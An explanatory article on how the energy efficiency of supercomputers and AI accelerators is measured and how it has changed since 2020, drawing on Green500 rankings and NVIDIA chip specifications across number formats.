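# Energy efficiency of computing hardware since 2020: floating-point operations per watt in supercomputers and AI accelerators

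## What operations per watt measures

The energy efficiency of computing hardware is the amount of arithmetic a machine performs per unit of electrical energy. Engineers usually state it as floating-point operations per second per watt, both for supercomputers that run scientific simulations and for accelerators, the parallel-arithmetic chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Efficiency matters in planning a large computer because electricity supply and cooling limit the machine's size. The energy needed to train a model equals the number of operations in the training run divided by the number the hardware performs per joule. Published figures for machines of the same generation can differ more than tenfold, in large part because they refer to different kinds of arithmetic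 and include different shares of the machine's power.

A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent, which sets the scale, and the remaining bits hold the significant digits, called the mantissa. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. People use the abbreviation for both the number of operations and the number per second. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) write FLOPs for the count and FLOPS for the speed. These differ only in the capitalization of the last letter, so FLOP/s is a clearer way to write the speed. They also follow the usual convention of counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Since this multiply-add is the basic step of matrix arithmetic,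 counting it as one operation would halve most efficiency figures.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. Dividing a speed in FLOP/s by a power in watts therefore cancels the seconds:

FLOP/s ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

*Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) applies this identity to Frontier TDS, the most energy-efficient supercomputer in the June 2022 rankings, converting its 62.684 billion FLOP/s per watt to 62.684 billion FLOP per joule. The inverse is about 16 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. Chip designers often use this inverse, for which smaller is better. One pJ per FLOP corresponds to a trillion FLOP per joule.

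### Number formats and the cost of a multiplication

A format's name gives its total number of bits, so FP64 uses 64 bits and FP4 uses only 4, enough for 16 different bit patterns. Scientific simulation generally relies on FP64. Neural networks tolerate lower precision, so accelerators also offer 16-bit and 8-bit formats and, more recently, FP4. Two common 16-bit formats are FP16, with 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and BF16, with 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) traces BF16 to a storage shortcut in Google's software, which kept only the upper 16 bits of each FP32 number. This preserved the range of FP32, which is wider than that of FP16. Google's engineers then built TPU multipliers that take BF16 inputs and add up the products in FP32.

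Using fewer bits saves energy mainly in multiplication. A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, pairing every digit of one number with every digit of the other. For two n-bit numbers, n² AND gates each produce a one-bit product, and an array of adders sums these into a 2n-bit result. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) explains that a multiplier therefore needs roughly n² gates and adders. Doubling the width quadruples the multiplier's area and power. Floating-point hardware multiplies only the mantissas and adds the exponents.

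In *FPnew* (2020), Mach, Schuiki and colleagues examined how the energy used by a complete floating-point unit varies with number format. They designed a unit for five formats, put it on a test chip in a 22-nanometre process, and calculated the energy of each instruction from power measurements and a calibrated simulation of the layout. The table gives their results for a single multiply-add, beside the square of the multiplier's width (the mantissa bits plus the implicit leading 1).

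| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Multiplier width squared | Energy per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2,809 | 26.7 pJ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 | 9.3 pJ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 | 4.9 pJ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 4.3 pJ |
| FP8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2.5 pJ |

The square of the significand width falls about 300-fold from FP64 to FP8, but the energy per operation falls only about tenfold because the multiplier is just part of the unit. In the layout of *TransDot* (2026), a newer design that extends down to FP4, the multiplier takes up 34.5 per cent of the area. Other circuits align numbers before addition, handle the exponents and return results to standard form. TransDot's energy per FLOP falls from 3.75 pJ in FP32 to 1.80 in FP16, 0.84 in FP8 and 0.41 in FP4. The unit draws roughly 7 milliwatts in every format, but it completes twice as many operations per second each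 time the width halves. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the operations per joule of a whole floating-point unit, and going from FP64 to FP32 can nearly triple them.

Efficiency also depends on operating conditions. When Mach and colleagues varied the supply voltage of their chip, FP64 efficiency rose from 75 billion FLOP per joule at the standard 0.8 volts to 178 billion at the most efficient setting. A chip's fastest setting is rarely its most efficient because a circuit generally needs less energy per operation when it runs slower at a lower voltage.

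### Matrix units

Arithmetic often accounts for less than half of a chip's energy consumption. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives figures for an older 45-nanometre process of 20 pJ for a 64-bit multiplication and 2,560 pJ for a 64-bit read from external memory. Newer processes have widened the gap. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 pJ at 45 nanometres to 1.31 pJ at 7, while an external memory access stayed at about 1,300 pJ. A 7-nanometre processor that read from external memory for every operation would use about a thousand times as much energy moving data as doing arithmetic.

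In matrix multiplication, hardware can fetch a number once and use it many times, which spreads the energy of the fetch over many operations. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications and about as many additions, but the inputs contain only 2N² numbers, so each number is used in N multiplications. Matrix units take advantage of this by multiplying whole blocks of numbers at a time. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, calls its matrix units tensor cores, and Google's TPUs use systolic arrays.

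A systolic array is a grid of multiply-add cells, each wired only to its neighbours. In a common arrangement for multiplying two matrices, each cell holds one number from the first matrix, while numbers from the second enter at one edge and move one cell per clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing number by its own, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and sends the new sum to the cell below. The finished results emerge at the bottom. Jouppi describes a TPU array of 256 × 256 cells that reuses each fetched value more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per computation more than tenfold. The cells need no complex control logic, and the wires between them are short. The saving applies only to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network but a varying share of scientific code.

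### Four boundaries for the watts

Energy savings in an arithmetic unit are proportionally smaller when the measurement includes more of the surrounding hardware. In the processor core that Mach and colleagues built around their unit, going from FP64 to FP8 cut the unit's energy use by a factor of 10.5 but the whole core's by only 38 per cent, because the rest of the core used almost as much energy as before. Packing several FP8 operations into one instruction cut the core's energy per operation by a further factor of 6.2. Efficiency figures for larger systems also depend on which hardware is counted, and the people who publish them use one of four boundaries.

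The narrowest boundary includes only the accelerator chip. Its power figure is usually the thermal design power (TDP), the rated power that the chip's cooling must handle. This can differ a good deal from what the chip draws on a given job. Desislavov and colleagues divide peak performance, the chip's theoretical maximum FLOP/s, by TDP. They consider the result accurate enough for trends but note that actual efficiency varies with the workload.

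A measurement at the server boundary includes the power used by every component in the server. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server contains eight H100 accelerators, two CPUs, four switch chips, ten solid-state drives and a set of network cards. NVIDIA rates the server's maximum power at about 10.2 kilowatts, of which the eight accelerators, at 700 watts each, account for 5.6 kilowatts.

The Green500 ranks supercomputers by efficiency twice a year, treating each as a whole system of many servers and the network that joins them. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) describes its measure as the speed a machine achieves on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in FP64, divided by the power the machine consumes. Calculations from chip specifications use a theoretical peak speed instead.

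The widest boundary is the whole facility, which also uses power to cool the equipment and distribute electricity to it. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a data centre divided by the power of its computing equipment. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) gives typical values between 1.1 and 1.6, so each watt of computing adds 0.1 to 0.6 watts of overhead.

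One more correction belongs to the numerator. Accelerators in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and some of their arithmetic may repeat earlier work. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the run turns into useful model arithmetic. Putting the terms together gives

useful FLOP per joule = (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) ÷ (equipment power in watts × PUE)

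For example, a facility with a utilisation of 40 per cent and a PUE of 1.2 achieves one third of the efficiency calculated from peak performance and equipment power.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Some studies report progress as a growth factor g, the multiple by which efficiency rises in a year, and others as a doubling time T in years. Over T years efficiency multiplies by g to the power T, so a doubling means gᵀ = 2. Taking logarithms gives

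T = ln 2 / ln g

Growth of 1.4x a year means a doubling every 0.693 / 0.336 = 2.06 years, and growth of 1.2x a year means a doubling every 0.693 / 0.182 = 3.8 years. Over a decade, 1.4x a year compounds to a factor of 29 and 1.2x to a factor of 6. A doubling time of T years corresponds to an annual growth factor of g = 2^(1/T).

### Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

For decades efficiency rose largely because transistors shrank. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues described the effect of reducing all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation of chips. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic. Each logic gate takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the chip, and each switches κ times faster. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the gate's capacitance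 times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the squared voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, or about 2.7. Multiplying the number of gates, their speed and the energy per event gives κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1, so a chip of the same size does far more work on the same power.

Dennard scaling broke down because voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage. Lowering that threshold exponentially increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off, at a rate that depends on temperature, which does not shrink with the transistor. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) observed that supply voltage had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, and called power the number one problem in chip design. Accounts date the end of Dennard scaling to between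 about 2000 and 2005. With voltage constant, the product above becomes κ² instead of 1, so power per unit of area would double with every generation if clock speeds kept rising, and cooling cannot keep up with that. A chip's performance is its power in watts times its operations per joule, so once cooling limits the watts, performance can grow only as fast as efficiency.

Koomey's law is an empirical trend in the same quantity, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. He originally found that computations per kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) had doubled every 1.5 years since 1975, a pace comparable to that since 1946, as he described in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* (2011). When he later looked closely at the years after 2000, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years and connected the slowdown with the end of Dennard scaling, as he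 recounted in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016). The annual growth factor had fallen from 1.59x to 1.31x. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip-maker AMD noted in Electronic Design that doubling every 1.5 years brings a 100-fold gain in a decade, compared with 16-fold for doubling every 2.5 years. These rates are for general computers at full output. For supercomputers between 2008 and 2023, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar found in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (2024) that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, or grew 1.35x a year.

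### One chip, three efficiencies

The calculated efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator varies widely with the number format and with which components' power is counted, even when every input is a manufacturer's rating. The chip has a TDP of up to 700 watts. NVIDIA lists a peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s for the tensor cores in FP64, which at 700 watts is 96 billion FLOP per joule. The listed BF16 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s assumes sparse matrices, in which the hardware can skip half the entries because they are zero. The dense peak is half that, about 990 trillion FLOP/s, which gives 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule, nearly fifteen times the FP64 value. A DGX H100 server with eight of these chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, including the power for its other components, and its dense BF16 efficiency is 0.78 trillion FLOP per joule.

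## Supercomputers measured on a benchmark

The H100 efficiencies implied by NVIDIA's ratings assume a chip at peak speed and rated power, whereas the Green500 ranks whole supercomputers by measured efficiency. Operators all run the same FP64 benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), measure the power used and submit the ratio of speed to power. Feng (2020), the computer scientist who maintains the ranking, dates its founding to September 2006 and its first list to November 2007. Only machines on the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, can enter. Scores are in GFLOP/s per watt (one GFLOP is a billion FLOP), and the power figure covers the computer but not the building's cooling. Because every machine does the same kind of arithmetic, scores from different years are easier to compare than chip specifications, though differences in metering and tuning remain.

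### From a benchmark run to a score

In an HPL run, the computer solves n linear equations in n unknowns. It first factors the n × n matrix of coefficients into two triangular matrices and then finds the unknowns one after another by substitution. The factorisation takes about (2/3)n³ FLOP, and dividing this number by the running time gives the speed. Operators choose n, usually making it large enough for the matrix to fill most of the memory. The arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so the processors spend less of their time waiting for data in a larger problem.

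LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026, can serve as an example. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give its n as 37,647,359, its speed as 2.198 EFLOP/s (one EFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP) and its power as 42.22 megawatts. The rest is arithmetic:

work: (2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10²² FLOP

time: 3.56 × 10²² FLOP ÷ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 16,200 seconds, or 4.5 hours

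energy: 42.22 × 10⁶ W × 16,200 s ≈ 6.8 × 10¹¹ joules, or 190 megawatt-hours

Dividing the work by the energy gives about 52 billion FLOP per joule, which is LineShine's score of 52.07 GFLOP/s per watt.

Power is harder to measure than speed, and the ranking accepts power measurements at three levels of rigour. Broadly, Level 1 lets operators meter part of the machine and scale the result up, Level 2 requires them to meter a larger part, and Level 3 requires them to meter the whole machine for the whole run. In November 2020, Preferred Networks (2020), a Japanese AI company, announced a Level 3 certification for its MN-3 supercomputer, which placed second in that month's ranking. The ranking tables omit the level, so readers cannot tell from them whether a score was fully metered or extrapolated.

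Many machines have no score because submitting a power figure is voluntary. In June 2020 only 206 of the 500 systems had one, and TOP500 (2020) entered an efficiency of zero for the rest. Those without a figure included Frontera, the eighth-fastest machine, and dozens of near-identical clusters belonging to unnamed Chinese internet and telecommunications companies. In June 2026 the seventh-place system, Microsoft's cloud machine Eagle, had no power figure. Operators with a poor result have little reason to submit it, so an average of the published scores probably overstates the efficiency of supercomputers. This bias affects the leading score less, though a more efficient machine could exist whose owner never entered it.

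An operator may also submit one run for speed and another for efficiency. TOP500 (2021) attributed the second-best score of November 2021, by Samsung's SSC-21, to a "power optimized run" of HPL. SSC-21's listed speed of 2.27 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP) and listed power of 103 kilowatts give 22 GFLOP/s per watt, but its score is 33.98. The mismatch is smaller for the recent leaders. KAIROS, a machine in Toulouse that has led since November 2025, is listed at 3.05 PFLOP/s and 46 kilowatts, which gives 66 GFLOP/s per watt, but its score is 73.28. Its operators probably obtained the higher figure in a second run at more energy-efficient settings.

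Cambridge's Wilkes-3 illustrates the effect of such settings. TOP500 (2021) listed it in June 2021 with 44,800 cores, 4.12 PFLOP/s and 147 kilowatts, and five months later with 26,880 cores, 2.29 PFLOP/s and 74 kilowatts. Speed per core had fallen by 7 per cent but power per core by 16 per cent, so the score rose from 28.14 to 30.80. The machine fell from 100th place to about 280th in the speed ranking. The French machine Adastra's score rose more, by 16 per cent, from 50.03 in June 2022 to 58.02 in November, with the same chips and no change in its listed speed or power.

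Smaller machines have an advantage too. TOP500 (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system of a given design grows. In HPL, each processor works on its own blocks of the matrix and regularly needs results from others. As processors are added, they spend more time waiting while still drawing power, and the network needs more switches. KAIROS has 13,056 cores. JUPITER, in Germany, uses the same design with 368 times as many cores and scores 63.32, which is 14 per cent less than KAIROS. Size does not fully determine the ranking. The Levante extension in Hamburg, also of this design, is smaller than ROMEO-2025 in Champagne-Ardenne but scores 69.43 against ROMEO's 70.91. Tuning may add to the small machines' advantage, since their operators lose little prestige by running them slowly.

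However, an efficient machine can be too slow to make the TOP500 list. Adastra 2 ranked third for efficiency in November 2024, when TOP500 listed it at 69.10 GFLOP/s per watt and 2.53 PFLOP/s. By June 2026, a machine needed 2.66 PFLOP/s to enter the list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

### The leaders since 2020

The best score in TOP500's *Green500 List for November 2019* (2019) was 16.88, for a prototype built with Fujitsu's A64FX processor. The table gives the leader of each list from June 2020 to June 2026.

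| List | Leading system | Main chip | GFLOP/s per watt (FP64, HPL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | MN-3, Japan | Preferred Networks MN-Core | 21.11 |
| November 2020 | DGX SuperPOD, United States | NVIDIA A100 | 26.20 |
| June 2021 | MN-3 | MN-Core | 29.70 |
| November 2021 | MN-3 | MN-Core | 39.38 |
| June 2022 | Frontier TDS, United States | AMD MI250X | 62.68 |
| November 2022 | Henri, United States | NVIDIA H100 | 65.09 |
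| June 2023 | Henri | H100 | 65.40 |
| November 2023 | Henri | H100 | 65.40 |
| June 2024 | JEDI, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | 72.73 |
| November 2024 | JEDI | GH200 | 72.73 |
| June 2025 | JEDI | GH200 | 72.73 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | GH200 | 73.28 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS | GH200 | 73.28 |

The list that TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November 2026 has the same ten fastest machines as June's and only 27 new systems. KAIROS ranked 445th by speed in June, so 27 newcomers could push it no lower than about 472nd, which would keep it on the list. It therefore probably still leads in efficiency, unless a newcomer or a better-tuned older machine beat 73.28 gigaflops per watt.

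The leading score rose 3.5-fold in the six years to June 2026, but the rate of growth differed greatly between two periods within that span. The tenth-placed machine's score helps distinguish changes at the very top from changes in the wider field.

| Period | First place | Growth factor | Tenth place | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to June 2022 | 21.1 to 62.7 | 1.72x a year | 14.7 to 29.9 | 1.43x a year |
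| June 2022 to June 2026 | 62.7 to 73.3 | 1.04x a year | 29.9 to 66.3 | 1.22x a year |
| Whole period | 21.1 to 73.3 | 1.23x a year | 14.7 to 66.3 | 1.29x a year |

The efficiency of the leading supercomputer nearly tripled in the first two years and rose 17 per cent in the next four. It has risen 0.8 per cent since JEDI took the lead in June 2024. At the pace of the last four years, efficiency would take almost 18 years to double.

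The wider field kept improving for longer as operators replaced old machines with designs close to the leader's. The leader was 2.1 times as efficient as the tenth-placed machine in June 2022, but only 1.1 times as efficient in June 2026. In the June 2026 ranking (TOP500, 2026), the first hundred machines have a median of about 52 GFLOP/s per watt. The hundredth, Perlmutter in California, scores 26.90, more than the leader of November 2020. Gains at tenth place have also slowed, with efficiency rising by only 1.3 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026.

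Benhari and colleagues compared Koomey's law with the efficiency of the Green500's leaders, which rose from 4.5 GFLOP/s per watt in 2013 to 65.39 in 2023. This 14.5-fold rise works out to 1.31x a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. That matches the slower pace Koomey found for the years after 2000, rather than his original doubling time of 1.5 years.

The agreement ended soon afterwards. If efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years from Henri's score in June 2023, the leader would have reached about 146 GFLOP/s per watt by June 2026, twice what KAIROS achieved. Extending the comparison to cover 2013 to 2026 lowers average growth to about 1.24x a year, or a doubling roughly every three years. Koomey's rates are for general computers, so Green500 results cannot refute his law for computing as a whole, but even the slower version has not held for FP64 supercomputing since 2023.

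### The rise up to June 2022

New chips account for less of the early growth than the table suggests. MN-3 used the same type of chip throughout, a deep-learning processor that Preferred Networks (2021) said it developed jointly with Kobe University. When MN-3 first led, TOP500 (2020) listed it with 2,080 cores, running at 1.62 PFLOP/s on 77 kilowatts. By November 2021 the entry had a fifth fewer cores but ran 35 per cent faster on 29 per cent less power. In June 2022 its score reached 40.90, almost double that of two years earlier. The improvement must have come largely from software, settings and hardware configuration.

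Scores for NVIDIA's A100, which appeared on the list in the same month as MN-3, rose similarly. Selene, NVIDIA's own A100 supercomputer, scored 20.52 in June 2020 and 23.98 that November, even though NVIDIA had doubled its size (TOP500, 2020). The best A100 machine of June 2022 scored 41.41. It used a 64-gigabyte version of the chip, so the comparison is not exact, but SSC-21 had already reached 33.98 with the 80-gigabyte version.

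The leading score rose by a factor of 2.97 from June 2020 to June 2022. MN-3's improvement on its own chip accounts for a factor of 1.94, and the step from MN-3's last score to that of the new leader, Frontier TDS, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.53. Spread over two years, the factor of 1.53 is growth of about 1.24x a year, which is a better estimate of what new hardware contributed than the overall rate of 1.72x a year.

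Frontier TDS is a test system of about one rack, built to the same design as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Both use AMD's MI250X accelerator, which has a much higher FP64 peak per watt than the A100. TOP500 (2022) ranked machines of this design in the first four places for efficiency. The full-size Frontier scored 52.23 gigaflops per watt, well above every A100 machine. By November 2022, six machines of this kind held second to seventh place, as HPCwire (2022) reported. The 2022 jump therefore reflected a new generation of hardware rather than unusually good tuning of a single rack. It added to the gains operators had made over the previous two years by learning to get more from the older generation.

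### The plateau after 2022

Every leader since November 2022 has used NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs. The first was Henri, a small H100 machine at the Flatiron Institute in New York. TOP500 (2022) lists it at 65.09 GFLOP/s per watt, 1.6 times the best A100 score. According to HPCwire, Feng said at the time that Henri did not quite reach the threefold improvement reported for the H100 over the A100. Later H100 machines improved only slightly on Henri's score, though HPCwire's reporter had thought they might do considerably better. Henri itself scored 65.40 after growing by 40 per cent (TOP500, 2023), and the most efficient H100 machine on the June 2026 list scores 68.18.

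The next gain came with the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and NVIDIA's own Grace processor in one package. JEDI, a small forerunner of JUPITER, used it to reach 72.73 gigaflops per watt (TOP500, 2024). A year later, TOP500 (2025) reported no changes in the ranking since the previous list. When KAIROS took first place, TOP500 (2025) noted that the top three machines had the same architecture. JEDI had used it too, so it is unsurprising that KAIROS's score was only 0.8 per cent higher. The top score has risen 17 per cent since June 2022, about as much as Adastra improved its own score in five months.

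AMD's next design after the MI250X, the MI300A, was modestly more efficient. Eni, an Italian energy company, owns two large machines from the same manufacturer. HPC6 uses the MI250X and achieves 56.48 gigaflops per watt, while HPC7 uses the MI300A and achieves 65.43, or 16 per cent more. HPC7 is also faster, so its higher efficiency does not come from a smaller size.

Unchanged hardware does not fully explain the plateau, because NVIDIA has since released the Blackwell generation. Blackwell may be absent from the top of the list because the new chips have gone to AI data centres rather than to supercomputing centres. If scarcity were the main cause, the few Blackwell machines on the list should score above the Hopper ones, but a small comparison at Taiwan's national supercomputing centre shows no clear advantage for Blackwell. The centre's Nano4-b, which uses the Blackwell B200, scores 31.47,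 while Nano 5, which uses the Hopper H100, scores 30.76 and Nano 4, which uses the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, scores 36.83. Tuning or configuration evidently holds back Nano 5 and Nano 4, since the best H100 and H200 machines reach 68.18 and 58.25. It may hold back Nano4-b as well, but no other Blackwell machine ranks among the hundred most efficient, so there is none to compare it with.

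Other recent chips provide similar but weaker evidence. CHIE-4, a much larger B200 machine owned by SoftBank, is among the 25 fastest supercomputers but not among the 100 most efficient. Two Cambridge machines with AMD's MI355X are also outside the 100 most efficient. Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new Top500 systems* described them as the first on the TOP500 to use that accelerator. All three machines either lack a power figure or score less than 26.90. Demand from AI may have had its main effect through chip design, as manufacturers gave less of each new accelerator to FP64 arithmetic.

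Low turnover is a weaker explanation. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, but by then the plateau had lasted four years. The June 2026 list had 44 new systems (Tarre, 2026, *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift*), and none took the lead. The November 2020 list also set a record for the fewest new entries (TOP500, 2020, *Highlights*), yet the leading score had risen by 24 per cent in the preceding six months. Fewer new systems mean fewer chances for a new leader, but the new systems' scores suggest that the hardware itself had stopped improving much at FP64.

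### The largest machines

The most efficient supercomputers are mostly small. KAIROS draws about as much power as a few dozen electric kettles, and matching JUPITER's speed would take more than 300 machines of its size. The six machines below are closer to what a government buys when it wants the most computing power available. The speeds and powers are from TOP500 (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

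| Machine | Main processor | HPL speed (EFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | GFLOP/s per watt | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | Fujitsu A64FX (CPU only) | 0.442 | 29.90 | 14.8 | 82% |
| Frontier, United States | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 24.61 | 55.0 | 66% |
| Aurora, United States | Intel GPU Max | 1.012 | 38.70 | 26.2 | 51% |
| El Capitan, United States | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 29.69 | 60.9 | 64% |
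| JUPITER, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | 1.000 | 15.79 | 63.3 | 82% |
| LineShine, China | LX2 (CPU only) | 2.198 | 42.22 | 52.1 | 80% |

Efficiency growth also slowed after 2022 among the largest machines. Fugaku, the fastest machine in June 2020, scored 14.67 gigaflops per watt. Frontier, the fastest in June 2022, scored 52.23, a 3.6-fold improvement in two years. The most efficient machine above one EFLOP/s is now JUPITER, which is 21 per cent more efficient than Frontier was at its debut. That is growth of about 5 per cent a year, close to the rate among the small machines that lead in efficiency. LineShine, now the fastest machine, scores 52.07, slightly below Frontier's first score.

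Operators can trade efficiency for speed, as they did with Frontier. At its debut, Frontier reached 1.102 EFLOP/s on 21.1 megawatts. By June 2024 it reached 1.206 EFLOP/s at 56.97 GFLOP/s per watt, which implies almost the same power. A later run was another 12 per cent faster, at 1.353 EFLOP/s, but it used about 16 per cent more power, and efficiency fell to 54.98 GFLOP/s per watt. El Capitan's operators raised both speed and efficiency after June 2025, from 1.742 to 1.809 EFLOP/s and from 58.89 to 60.94 GFLOP/s per watt.

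Aurora uses more than twice as much energy per operation as Frontier, partly because it reaches a low share of its peak speed on HPL. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's compilers, told HPCwire that machines usually reach 70 to 85 per cent, while Aurora reaches 51 per cent. Idle circuits still consume power, so a low share reduces efficiency. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if Aurora reached its theoretical peak on the power it draws now, it would deliver only 51 GFLOP/s per watt, less than Frontier. El Capitan also falls below Dongarra's usual range, yet it is the second most efficient machine in the table.

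LineShine is the most surprising entry because it has no accelerators. Fugaku, the other CPU-only machine, uses 3.5 times as much energy per operation. LineShine's LX2 processor has 304 cores at 1.55 gigahertz, while Fugaku's has 48 at 2.2 gigahertz. Slower cores can run at a lower voltage, which probably explains part of the difference. The result suggests that an efficient FP64 supercomputer may not need GPUs, at least for a benchmark as regular as HPL.

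In November 2020, TOP500 estimated that reaching one EFLOP/s at the efficiency of that month's most efficient system would take 38 megawatts, not counting any extra equipment for a larger machine. Aurora later reached one EFLOP/s using close to that much power. Frontier had already passed one EFLOP/s on 21.1 megawatts, and JUPITER has since reached it on 15.8 megawatts.

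## What manufacturers' specifications show

FP64 performance in supercomputers is a poor guide to progress in AI hardware, because AI training runs mostly in formats of 16 bits or fewer and chip designers have concentrated on those. Efficiency estimates for AI accelerators usually come from data sheets rather than metered runs, dividing a chip's dense peak throughput by its thermal design power (TDP). By this measure, NVIDIA's flagship accelerators became about 2.3 times as efficient in BF16 between 2020 and 2025. The gain is nearly 14-fold when each chip is rated in the narrowest floating-point format it supports.

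### From a data sheet to an efficiency

NVIDIA lists the A100's peak BF16 speed as 312 trillion FLOP/s for dense matrices and 624 trillion for sparse ones, but for the H100 it lists only the sparse speed of 1,979 trillion. Comparing 312 with 1,979 makes the H100 look more than six times as fast as the A100, when the like-for-like ratio is 3.2.

For the B200, the first widely sold chip of the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives 36,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for a board of eight GPUs. This again assumes sparsity. The TDP is up to 1,000 watts per GPU, so the calculation is

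dense peak per GPU: 36,000 trillion ÷ 2 ÷ 8 = 2,250 trillion FLOP/s

efficiency: 2,250 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 1,000 W = 2.25 trillion FLOP per joule

The table applies the same method to four NVIDIA chips. It lists the B200 twice because NVIDIA also offers it at a higher power limit.

| Chip | Year | TDP (W) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM | 2020 | 400 | 0.78 | none | none |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 | none |
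| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| B200, higher limit | 2024 | 1,200 | 2.1 | about 4.2 | 8.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 1.8 | about 3.6 | 10.7 |

*Efficiencies in trillions of FLOP per joule, from dense peak performance and TDP.*

The last two rows rely on secondary sources. Their BF16 speeds, both 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, come from *Peak performance hardware on different precisions*, a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Their power ratings and FP4 speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The FP8 values in these rows assume twice the BF16 speed, as on the H100 and the 1,000-watt B200. Tom's Hardware lists FP8 speeds of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 and 10,000 trillion for the B300, but the B300 figure is probably for sparse calculations and the B200 figure for dense ones.

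### Growth in BF16 and in the narrowest format

On paper, the B300 is less efficient than the B200 in BF16 but more efficient in FP4. Its BF16 efficiency is 14 per cent below that of a B200 at 1,200 watts and 21 per cent below that of a B200 at 1,000 watts. Its FP4 efficiency is 29 and 19 per cent higher, respectively. The two chips share a manufacturing process and a packaging method, and each consists of two dies of the largest size that chip-making equipment can print. NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores for NVFP4, its own version of FP4, and raised their speed in that format by half. In exchange, it reduced FP64 performance and cut 8-bit integer performance from 4,500 trillion operations per second to about 300 trillion.

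The 14 per cent fall in BF16 operations per watt is entirely due to the power rating, which rose by 200 watts while BF16 speed stayed the same. The actual fall may be smaller, because the B300's TDP has to cover the most demanding FP4 work and a larger memory, and the chip may draw well under 1,400 watts in BF16. Still, NVIDIA evidently focused that generation's design effort on FP4 rather than BF16.

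The next table gives growth since the A100, using release dates from Epoch AI's hardware table. The B200 figures are for the 1,000-watt version.

| From the A100 (May 2020) to | BF16 | Growth factor | Narrowest format | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (September 2022) | 1.8-fold | 1.29x a year | 3.6-fold (FP8) | 1.73x a year |
| B200 (March 2024) | 2.9-fold | 1.32x a year | 11.5-fold (FP4) | 1.89x a year |
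| B300 (August 2025) | 2.3-fold | 1.17x a year | 13.7-fold (FP4) | 1.65x a year |

The B200's growth rates are somewhat too high because they count to March 2024, when NVIDIA announced the chip. Epoch AI still described Blackwell as upcoming that October. Counting to the end of 2024 lowers growth to about 1.26x a year in BF16 and 1.70x in the narrowest format. On any of these dates, BF16 efficiency grew by 17 to 32 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half to four and a half years. Efficiency in the narrowest format doubled in less than a year and a half.

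The B300 performs 13.7 times as many operations per watt in FP4 as the A100 does in BF16. This combines a 2.3-fold gain in BF16 between the two chips with a sixfold gain from switching from BF16 to FP4 on the B300. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the improvement came from using fewer bits.

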